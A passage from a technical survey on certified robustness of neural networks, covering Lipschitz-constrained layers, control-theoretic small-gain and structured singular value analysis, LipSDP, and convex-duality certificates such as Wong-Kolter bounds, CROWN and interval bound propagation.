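The weak point is $L$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, and that the product bound is often loose. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is $2\times2=4$. For ten such pairs in a row, the product bound exceeds a million,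 and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. LipSDP gets tighter bounds by solving a semidefinite program, but this takes much more computation.

### Layers that cannot amplify

Designers can build a network with a known bound on its Lipschitz constant instead of estimating the constant afterward. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. The simplest method, spectral normalization, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. In the example, this halves both layers, so together they multiply every input by 1/4, while the bound is 1. The bound is still four times the true value, and the spread of the scores has fallen by three-quarters.

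Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so in a chain of purely orthogonal layers the product bound is exact. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of training such layers into three families:

- A penalty in the training loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the parameter can be an angle, and the layer rotates its input by that angle whatever its value.
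- The training algorithm itself moves from one orthogonal matrix to another and never leaves the set.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the second approach in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They build the layers of their network, BRONet, from reflections and apply them to images through a Fourier transform.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third in *LipNeXt*. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so they replace convolutions with shifts between orthogonal matrices. Their activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, so, unlike ReLU, it never shortens a vector.

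A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't by itself make a network robust. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by a large enough number brings its constant below 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certificates don't improve. Training has to widen the margins, and one common loss is zero only when the right class leads by at least $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, the lead that a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ requires.

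### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for networks trained with additional synthetic images. All radii are Euclidean.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
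| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network whose training only penalizes a large Lipschitz constant.

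Larger networks helped on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they needed more data. Without synthetic images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 108/255, the largest radius in the table, changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly. The usual max-norm attack changes every value by up to 8/255, giving a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius about four times the largest in the table to cover that attack.

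The certified figures are also far below the results of adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison classified 87.3% of images correctly under attack at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. Accuracy under attack can be too high because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, and certified accuracy can be too low because the certificate may be too cautious. The networks also differ, since only LipNeXt has to meet the Lipschitz constraint.

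The constraint doesn't rule out high accuracy. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues, which makes no errors when the classes lie far enough apart, can score each class by the negative of its distance from the input. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes each score by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the scores change slowly enough to satisfy the constraint. The difficulty is learning a close approximation to this classifier from a sample with the available layers.

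Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, does not fit this scheme. It weights its inputs by scores that are products of inputs, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. For example, if two tokens have the values 0 and 100, and each token's score is its product with the first, then both scores are 0 and the first token's output is the plain average, 50. Changing the first value from 0 to 0.001 raises the output to about 52.5, a change 2,500 times as large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable with those of convolutional networks.

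### No loop to destabilize

In a feedback loop, a gain of one separates signals that die out from signals that may grow forever. A feedforward classifier has no such threshold, because a perturbation passes through each layer once and comes out with a finite size, however large the layers' gains are. "1-Lipschitz" is therefore only a convenient scale, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 has the same certificates as a 1-Lipschitz network if its margins are ten times as wide. The multiplication of gains along a chain carries over from control theory, but the stability theorem that Zames built on it does not.

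Adversarial training matches the H-infinity control game only in part. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) treats a network's layers as successive moments in time and its weights as the controls. Adversarial training then becomes a special case of H-infinity control in which the adversary disturbs only the starting state. In the usual control problem, the disturbance acts at every moment and the controller reacts to what it measures, whereas the learner has to fix all the weights before the attacker moves.

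This view does suggest a way to train with less computation. Since the adversary acts only at the first layer, an algorithm can compute the gradient through the later layers once and reuse it for several attack steps. Seidman and colleagues proved a convergence guarantee for this method, but their proof assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation. The error in their bound grows with the square of the number of steps that reuse the gradient, so too many such steps can make training worse.

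The small-gain theorem applies when a network is part of a feedback loop, for instance when it steers a vehicle from sensor readings. If the network returns zero for a zero input, its gain is at most its Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 5, the loop is stable when the rest of it has a gain below 0.2.

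## Structured and unstructured uncertainty

The small-gain theorem reduces everything unknown about a system to one number, its gain. Engineers often also know where the errors can occur. A motor may be weaker than specified, and a valve on the same machine may open too far, but the signal to the motor doesn't leak into the valve. A test that uses only the gain still has to allow for such leaks.

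### The structured singular value

To analyse an uncertain machine, control engineers put everything they know into one system, $M$, and all the errors into another, $\Delta$. At any single frequency, both are matrices of complex numbers. $\Delta$ turns a signal $z$ into $w=\Delta z$, and $M$ turns $w$ back into $z=Mw$. The uncertainty is unstructured if $\Delta$ can be any matrix up to a given size, measured by its largest singular value, $\bar\sigma$. It is structured if the nonzero entries of $\Delta$ can lie only in known places, usually in blocks along the diagonal.

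Scherer's *Theory of Robust Control* shows that uncertainty is structured whenever errors occur in different components. For example, a computer may run a slightly different controller from the one the engineer designed, and the machine may differ from its model. Each error acts on its own signals, so $\Delta$ has two diagonal blocks, even if the engineer knows nothing about what is inside either block.

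The loop becomes unstable when signals can circulate in it without any outside input, which happens when $\det(I-M\Delta)=0$. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\left\{\bar\sigma(\Delta)\;:\;\Delta\text{ has the given structure and }\det(I-M\Delta)=0\right\}}$$

with $\mu(M)=0$ if no such $\Delta$ exists. The smallest error that destabilizes the loop therefore has size $1/\mu$. If $\Delta$ can be any matrix, $\mu$ equals $\bar\sigma(M)$ and the small-gain test is exact. According to Safonov and Fan, the stability margin $1/\mu$ got its own name and symbol in 1980, and Doyle introduced the letter $\mu$ in 1982.

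Take two channels with one unknown number in each:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1&0\\0&\delta_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det(I-M\Delta)=1-\delta_1\delta_2$$

The determinant is zero only if $\delta_1\delta_2=1$, so at least one of the errors must have size 1 or more. Errors of exactly 1 in both channels make it zero, so $\mu=1$. But the largest singular value of $M$ is 10, so if $\Delta$ could be any matrix, a single entry of 0.1 in its lower left corner would destabilize the loop by feeding the first channel's signal into the second.

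| What the engineer allows for | Smallest destabilizing error |
| --- | --- |
| An error in one channel at a time | none |
| Errors in both channels at once | 1 |
| Any matrix, including leaks between channels | 0.1 |

The last row is too cautious by a factor of ten. The first row is more dangerously wrong because it implies that the loop tolerates errors of any size. Safonov and Fan report that engineers in the 1970s still designed such systems one loop at a time, although Howard Rosenbrock had warned in 1971 about simultaneous changes. Doyle published a counterexample to the practice in 1979.

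### Rescaling

The 10 in $M$ depends partly on the choice of units. If we measure the first channel's signals in units ten times as large, both nonzero entries of $M$ become 1, and so does its largest singular value. The errors stay the same, because each $\delta$ relates two signals in the same channel.

In general, let $D$ be an invertible matrix that commutes with every allowed $\Delta$. For separate scalar errors, any diagonal matrix with positive entries will do. Then

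$$\det(I-M\Delta)=\det(I-DMD^{-1}\Delta)$$

so rescaling leaves $\mu$ unchanged, although it can change $\bar\sigma$ a great deal. This gives

$$\rho(M)\;\le\;\mu(M)\;\le\;\inf_D\,\bar\sigma(DMD^{-1})$$

where $\rho(M)$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $M$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so both bounds equal 1 with $D=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,1)$. Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1000 and 0.001 would make the small-gain test 1000 times too cautious, but the rescaled bound would still be exact.

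The upper bound is tractable because, as Packard and Doyle show, the scalings that bring the largest singular value below a given level satisfy a linear matrix inequality. The lower bound becomes exact if we first multiply $M$ by the best unitary matrix with the same structure as $\Delta$, but the search for that matrix can stop at a local maximum. Their iterative method for this search worked well in practice, though it occasionally failed to converge or stopped below $\mu$.

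### When the rescaled bound is exact

The rescaled bound equals $\mu$ if $\Delta$ consists of at most three full complex blocks, each of which can be any complex matrix up to the size limit. With four blocks, the bound can exceed $\mu$. Packard and Doyle give a four-by-four example in which the bound is 1 and $\mu$ is about 0.873.

The bound is looser when one unknown number appears in several places, as a mass might in the equations of motion. With two complex numbers that each appear twice, it can come close to 2.41 while $\mu$ is below 1. *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of Scaling* (Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, 1997) covers a version of the bound that also allows real numbers. This version is guaranteed to be exact if and only if twice the number of repeated numbers, real or complex, plus the number of full complex blocks is at most 3.

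The distinction between real and complex errors matters because a complex error can shift the phase of a signal, while a real error, such as one in a mass or a spring constant, cannot. Let $M$ be the scalar $i$. The complex error $-i$, of size 1, makes $1-M\Delta$ zero, but no real error does, however large. So $\mu$ is 1 for a complex error and 0 for a real one. A designer who treats a real parameter as complex is therefore guarding against errors that cannot occur.

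Computing $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved this in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* for errors that are all real or a mixture of real and complex, and *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) proved it for purely complex ones. Engineers therefore work with upper and lower bounds on $\mu$. Helmersson, in *Robust Multivariable Control*, puts the usual gap between $\mu$ and the upper bound at about 15%. That is a small loss for most designs, but Treil concludes in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* that no fixed factor limits the gap for matrices of every size.

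Designing a controller to make $\mu$ small is harder than checking a finished one. Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method even for minimizing the upper bound. The usual approach alternates between designing the best H-infinity controller for a fixed scaling and improving the scaling for that controller.

### The same rescaling inside a network

The product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant has the same weakness as the small-gain test. Consider a network with two layers, $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$, and a ReLU between them. Each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the network computes

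$$0.1\max(0,10x_1)=\max(0,x_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\max(0,0.1x_2)=\max(0,x_2)$$

so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound assumes that the direction the first layer amplifies is also the direction the second layer amplifies. Here the ReLU would have to move a signal from one hidden unit to the other for that to happen.

ReLU satisfies $\max(0,dt)=d\max(0,t)$ for any positive $d$, so we can multiply $W_1$ by $D=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ on the left and $W_2$ by $D^{-1}$ on the right without changing what the network computes. Both weight matrices then become the identity, and the product bound drops to 1.

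### LipSDP

Rescaling uses the fact that each hidden unit acts only on its own input. LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the shape of the activation function. The slope of a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh unit always lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by $s$, its output therefore changes by some $t$ between 0 and $s$, so

$$t\,(s-t)\ge0$$

This is a quadratic constraint. It replaces the exact activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies. For a change $\Delta x$ in the network's input and the resulting change $\Delta y$ in its output, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\gamma$ and for multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$, one for each hidden unit, such that

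$$\gamma\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,t_i(s_i-t_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $t_i$. In an actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so $\sqrt\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound. The $s_i$ and $\Delta y$ depend linearly on $\Delta x$ and the $t_i$, so the search is a semidefinite program. In the diagonal example it finds the true constant, with multipliers 0.01 and 100, the squares of the entries of $D$.

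LipSDP can succeed where rescaling fails. The function $f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its layers have norm $\sqrt2$, and no rescaling brings the product below 2. If $x$ changes by $a$ and the two hidden units change by $t_1$ and $t_2$, then

$$a^2-(t_1-t_2)^2=(a-t_1-t_2)^2+2t_1(a-t_1)+2t_2(a-t_2)$$

No term on the right is negative, so the output changes by at most $|a|$. LipSDP finds this proof with $\gamma=1$ and both multipliers equal to 1.

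The bound can still be too loose. The function $f(x)=x$ gets a bound of 2 when it is written as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, because the quadratic constraints allow both units to be active at once, which never happens for this function.

The original version of LipSDP included multipliers that link pairs of units in a layer, intended to reduce such losses. They are valid only if the difference between two units' changes always obeys the same inequality as a single unit's change, and it does not. Suppose the input of one ReLU unit rises from −2 to −1 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. The input changes are equal, but the output changes are 0 and 1, so the expression that should be nonnegative is −1. For the ramp, the faulty constraint would force $t_1=t_2$ and give an incorrect Lipschitz constant of 0. The corrected method uses only one multiplier per unit.

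### Bounds for larger networks

In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) describe LipSDP as the tightest method with a polynomial-time guarantee for these activation functions. They also show that the product bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers, so LipSDP's bound is never looser than the product bound. LipSDP is difficult to use on large networks because the matrix in its semidefinite program has a row for every input, hidden unit and output. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units needs more than 10,000 rows.

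Any valid set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so a method can save computation by calculating multipliers from a formula instead of searching for the best ones. ECLipsE-Fast does this layer by layer, using the same multiplier for all units in a layer and computing about one matrix norm per layer. Syed and Hu point out that it chooses each layer's multiplier without accounting for later layers, and they derive several alternatives. One gives each unit its own multiplier, based on a row sum of a matrix.

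For the diagonal network, ECLipsE-Fast lowers the product bound only from 100 to about 71, because it uses one multiplier for two very different units. The row-sum formula gives exactly 1. For the ramp, ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41, but changing a constant that it fixes at 1 brings the bound arbitrarily close to 1. In Syed and Hu's tests on various networks, their bounds improved on those from ECLipsE-Fast. It is hard to know in advance which formula will be tightest for a given network, but all are valid, so a user can compute several bounds and keep the lowest.

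### Networks in feedback loops

When a network controls a machine, its inputs and outputs are signals that vary over time. An integral quadratic constraint extends the inequality for a single unit to such signals by requiring that a quadratic expression in a component's input and output, summed over time, never be negative. For example, if an unknown component with input $p$ and output $q$ has gain at most $h$, the sum of $h^2p^2-q^2$ over time is never negative. Engineers can describe actuator limits, time delays and neural networks with such constraints and combine the constraints in one stability test.

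*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test that engineers have had to choose between. One keeps a constraint for every hidden unit, so it gets larger as the whole network does. The other, a small-gain test, needs only the network's Lipschitz bound but discards information about how the network and the machine interact. The paper's method keeps part of that information, and the size of its main matrix inequalities depends only on the widths of the last two layers, however deep the network is. It includes the small-gain test as a special case.

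Quadratic constraints are needlessly conservative when the designer knows the nonlinearity exactly. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses them only for the unknown parts of a system and checks the known parts directly with α,β-CROWN, a program that splits the set of possible states into smaller pieces and bounds each piece. In experiments, this method certified regions up to 78 times as large as those certified by a method that used quadratic constraints throughout. It also trained the controllers to enlarge the certified region, so some of the gain may come from training rather than from using fewer quadratic constraints.

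### The norm ball as an unstructured set

A norm ball around an image leaves out structure, much as a full block does. Many changes to real photographs depend on only a few numbers, such as one for brightness or two for a horizontal and vertical shift, but the max-norm ball lets every pixel change independently.

Suppose a camera's exposure can raise or lower all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, up to 20/255. The smallest max-norm ball that contains these changes has radius 20/255, but it also contains every other pattern of changes up to that size. If half the weights of a linear classifier are 0.01 and the other half are −0.01, the exposure change doesn't affect the score, while the worst pattern in the ball changes it by 2.4. Training against the ball would sacrifice accuracy to protect against changes that exposure can't cause.

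The ball can also leave out harmless changes. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255.

Robustness in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. In 3,072 dimensions, the max-norm ball of radius 8/255 contains a Euclidean ball of radius only 0.031, while the usual Euclidean benchmark uses a radius of 0.5. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains a max-norm ball of radius about 2.3/255. A network may be more robust than these guarantees imply, but its training objective does not encourage the extra robustness.

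Even in a linear problem, the best defence depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Suppose the label is $y=\pm1$, one feature equals $y$, and 100 others equal $0.1y$. The table shows how large a perturbation three linear classifiers can withstand. All three classify unaltered data perfectly.

| Weights | Max norm | Euclidean norm | 1-norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
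| 10 on the first feature, 1 on the others | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 on every feature | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11 |

Each classifier is optimal for one of the norms. Switching from the first to the last increases the 1-norm tolerance elevenfold and cuts the max-norm tolerance to about a ninth.

The backdoor experiments of Gao and colleagues give some indirect evidence about deep networks, since whether a backdoor survived depended largely on the perturbations used in training. Scherer similarly warns control engineers that a controller robust against one class of errors generally has no guarantee against another.

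### How much conservatism is worth paying for

Critics of worst-case design object that it gives up performance to guard against cases that never occur. Some of this waste comes from poor descriptions of the uncertainty, and better descriptions can remove it without using probabilities. Rescaling removed a factor of 10 in the control example and a factor of 100 in the network, and every guarantee still held.

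Robust optimization still gives up some performance to guard against cases that are possible but very unlikely. For the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, the worst perturbation of 8/255 per pixel changes the score by 0.96, about 55 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

Worst-case design is justified in the same way as Wald's rule, because its guarantee holds however likely each case is, even if an opponent chooses the case. But the designer must still decide which cases are possible, and a more detailed description leaves more room for error. In the two-channel example, a structured analysis guarantees stability for errors up to 0.9 in each channel. If the channels are in fact connected, a leak of 0.1 can destabilize the loop. The unstructured test, which seemed ten times too cautious, would have revealed this risk. Some conservatism is therefore reasonable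 as protection against mistakes in the model's structure.

For image classifiers, the right amount of structure depends on what the attacker can change. The full ball suits an attacker who can edit every pixel of the image file, but one who can only put a sticker on a road sign has far fewer options. Training against the full ball may then reduce accuracy and still leave the classifier vulnerable to the sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255.

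## Convex duality in certified neural network defences

A Lipschitz certificate uses a single number to bound how much the network can amplify a change to any input. Near a given image, the actual amplification may be much smaller, because many hidden units stay off whatever the attacker does. Other certificates therefore bound the worst case around each image separately, using the duality that turns a robust linear constraint into a finite one.

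### Why the exact worst case is hard to compute

Let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class. No allowed perturbation fools the classifier if the margin over every rival stays positive throughout the norm ball. To verify an image, we therefore need to find the minimum of $m(x+\delta)$ over the ball for each rival.

A ReLU unit is either off and returns 0, or on and returns its input. If we knew the state of every unit, the network would be linear and a linear program would find the minimum. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and the problem is NP-complete. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can take several hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 units. The difficulty comes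 from the unstable units, whose inputs can change sign within the ball.

For a guarantee, a floor under the margin is enough. If the floor is positive, so is the true minimum. If it is negative, the image may or may not be safe. Since a low margin means a high loss, a floor under the margin gives a ceiling on the loss:

$$\text{loss under an attack}\;\le\;\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\text{loss computed from the floors}$$

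Adversarial training minimizes the left-hand side. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, consider this risky because the left-hand side is too low wherever the attack works badly, so minimizing it can favour networks that merely defeat the attack. The right-hand side is too high wherever the bound is loose, so minimizing it tends to favour networks with tighter bounds.

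### From a ReLU to a triangle to a dual bound

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, start by finding limits $l$ and $u$ for the input $z$ of each hidden unit. In the first layer, the dual norm gives these limits exactly. They then replace each unstable ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph between $l$ and $u$. This region is a triangle:

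$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Minimizing the margin subject to these inequalities is a linear program. Every value the real network can produce satisfies the inequalities, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the true margin. Solving the program takes a lot of computation for large networks, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, in which any feasible point gives a lower bound.

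For one hidden layer, with $z=Wx+b$ and $m=c+v\cdot h$, we can write the result out in full. If $v_j$ is negative, a large $h_j$ does the damage, so we replace $h_j$ with the top side of its triangle. If $v_j$ is positive, we replace $h_j$ with a line $\alpha_jz_j$, which lies below the ReLU for any slope $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. The coefficient of $z_j$ is then

$$\mu_j=\begin{cases}v_j\,u_j/(u_j-l_j) & \text{if } v_j<0\\ \alpha_j\,v_j & \text{if } v_j\ge0\end{cases}$$

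For a unit that is always on, $\mu_j=v_j$, and for one that is always off, $\mu_j=0$. Everything is now linear in $\delta$, so the dual norm gives the worst perturbation in the max-norm ball:

$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;c+\mu\cdot(Wx+b)-\sum_{\substack{j\text{ unstable}\\ v_j<0}}\mu_j\,l_j-\varepsilon\lVert W^T\mu\rVert_1$$

The slopes $\alpha_j$ are the free dual variables. The calculation starts at the output and multiplies by a slope at each ReLU, then by $W^T$. Ordinary training computes gradients the same way, but with the derivative of the ReLU in place of the slope. Wong and Kolter therefore describe the dual as a separate network that runs backwards.

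For a deeper network, the method repeats these steps layer by layer. To find $l$ and $u$ for a unit in a later layer, it treats that unit as the output. Salman and colleagues note that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers, and that loose limits in early layers make the later ones looser.

The lower bounds are simple functions of the weights, so the learner can minimize a loss computed from them by gradient descent. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network with a test error below 5.8% under any perturbation with a max norm of up to 0.1.

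The certificate can also detect attacks on new inputs if we flag every image that it fails to certify. If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon$ and changed the network's answer, the original image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one and gets a different answer, so the altered image can't be certified. This test therefore flags every such attack, but it also flags some harmless images.

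### Small networks by hand

Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

$$z=2x-1,\qquad h=\max(0,z),\qquad m=1+2h$$

At $x=1$ the margin is 3. An attacker with $\varepsilon=1$ can choose any $x$ from 0 to 2, so $z$ runs from −1 to 3. The worst the attacker can do is switch the unit off, which leaves a margin of 1.

To get the floor from duality, we give the constraints $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$ the multipliers $p$ and $q$, neither of them negative, with $p+q=2$. (The top side of the triangle doesn't matter here.) Then

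$$m=1+ph+qh\;\ge\;1+qz\;\ge\;1-q$$

for any $q$ between 0 and 2. The slope in the general formula is $\alpha=q/2$, so the floor is $1-2\alpha$.

| Slope $\alpha$ | Reason for choosing it | Floor under the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | best dual solution | 1 |
| 3/4 | parallel to the top side of the triangle | −0.5 |
| 1 | closest to the ReLU over the whole range | −1 |

All three floors are valid, but only the first proves that the input is safe. The method Fast-Lin always uses the parallel line, while CROWN picks the slope that fits the ReLU more closely. In this example the closer fit gives the worst floor, because it is poor at the values the attacker would choose. The newer program α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) by gradient steps.

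The linear program is exact here because it has a solution at a corner of the triangle, and all three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU. With two units, it can be inexact. Let $x=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$, let both units compute $\max(0,x)$, and let $m=0.4+h_1-h_2$. The units cancel, so the margin is always 0.4. But at $x=0$ the triangles allow $h_1=0$ together with $h_2=\tfrac12$, so the program's minimum is −0.1. Each triangle constrains only one unit, and nothing in the program requires $h_1=h_2$. Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a unit, but many of their units have related inputs.

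### Differences from the robust counterpart

A robust counterpart and a certified defence both replace an inner worst case with a dual problem that can be merged with the outer minimization. The new problem is equivalent to the original for a linear constraint, but for a network it gives only a bound, because the triangle relaxation enlarges the adversary's options before the dual is taken. Robust optimization has a term for such a bound, a safe approximation.

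Salman and colleagues proved that strong duality holds for the relaxed problem under mild conditions, so any gap between the best dual bound and the true minimum comes from the triangle relaxation. They also proved that taking the dual of the original nonconvex problem, without relaxing it first, gives the same best lower bound as the best convex relaxation of each unit.

The outer problems also differ. A robust linear program is convex in the plan, so software finds the best robust plan. Because certified training is not convex in the weights, it may end with a mediocre network, though that network's certificates are still valid.

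Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, tried to use more of the methods of robust optimization. One of them, Dick den Hertog, had worked with Ben-Tal on robust counterparts of nonlinear constraints. They point out that the known methods are hard to apply because neural networks are neither convex nor concave, and also because the methods often add variables and constraints for every training example, which standard deep learning software handles badly.

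The RUB method splits each layer into a convex and a concave part. In a network with one hidden layer, for instance, the units that raise an incorrect class's score relative to the correct class's score together form a convex function of the input, and those that lower it form a concave one. Replacing the concave part with a linear upper bound makes the whole expression convex. A convex function on a 1-norm ball reaches its maximum at a corner, and the ball has only two corners per input value. RUB can therefore bound the worst case over infinitely many perturbations by checking a finite number of corners, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

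RUB needs no limits on the hidden units, but its guarantee covers only the 1-norm, and the long list takes a lot of memory. In the paper's experiments, RUB was substantially more robust than competing methods against large perturbations. A simpler method, aRUB, works for other norms by treating the network's outputs as linear near each image. It matched the best competitors on small perturbations but gives no guarantee, because the outputs are not exactly linear.

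### Semidefinite certificates

Raghunathan and colleagues published their certificate at about the same time as Wong and Kolter. It covers networks with one hidden layer and begins with the gradient. If $\lVert\nabla m\rVert_1$ never exceeds $G$, a max-norm perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon G$. The gradient is $W^T\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_j$ is the slope of unit $j$ and lies between 0 and 1. Writing the 1-norm as a maximum over a vector $t$, we get

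$$G=\max_{s\in[0,1]^n,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\;t^TW^T\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$$

Computing this maximum resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues adapt an approximation for MAXCUT. After rescaling $s$, they collect 1, $t$ and $s$ in a vector $y$ with entries between −1 and 1. The objective becomes $\tfrac14y^TMy$, where the matrix $M$ depends only on the weights. This equals $\tfrac14\langle M,P\rangle$, where $P=yy^T$ and $\langle M,P\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The matrix $yy^T$ has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. They then solve a semidefinite program, which maximizes $\tfrac14\langle M,P\rangle$ over all symmetric matrices $P$ with these two properties, including those that cannot be written as $yy^T$.

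Solving it at every training step would be too slow, and here too duality helps. For any vector $c$,

$$\langle M,P\rangle=\langle M-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}\;\le\;D\,\lambda^+\!\left(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\right)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0)$$

where $D$ is the number of rows of $M$ and $\lambda^+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all are negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of $P$ add up to at most $D$. Every $c$ therefore gives a valid ceiling, and computing it takes one eigenvalue. Training adjusts $c$ along with the weights.

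Since $M$ doesn't depend on the image, the same upper bound applies to every input. The method is thus a Lipschitz certificate for the max norm, and it can be loose because it assumes the gradient stays at its maximum throughout the perturbation. In the network with one hidden unit, the gradient is at most 4, so the lower bound on the margin is $3-4=-1$, even though the margin stops falling once the unit is off. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the paper's network had a clean error of 4.2% and a guarantee that no attack could raise the error above 35%.

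These certificates were loose on networks that had not been trained against them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter certificate for ReLU networks of any depth. The constraints $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$ describe a ReLU exactly, and the method relaxes the products. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained against it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a least-squares version of the attack and proved that the certificate is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually conservative for several layers.

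### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the certificate that takes the least computation. It computes upper and lower bounds on each unit from the bounds on the layer before. In the network with one hidden unit, $h$ lies between 0 and 3, so the margin is at least 1, and this bound is exact. In the network with two cancelling units, each $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound on the margin is $0.4+0-1=-0.6$, because IBP computes it as if every unit could take its worst value at the same time.

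Linear bound propagation instead bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the input. For the cancelling units, $h_1\ge x/2$ and $h_2\le(x+1)/2$. When we subtract, $x$ cancels and the lower bound is −0.1, as good as the linear program's. Fast-Lin and CROWN work this way, and Salman and colleagues show that Wong and Kolter's backward calculation is the same method in its dual form.

### The limit on single-unit relaxations

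The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU between $l$ and $u$. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its total input $z$, can therefore do no better than the linear program with the tightest possible $l$ and $u$. To find out how much this limit matters, Salman and colleagues solved that program exactly, which requires solving further linear programs for every hidden unit. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

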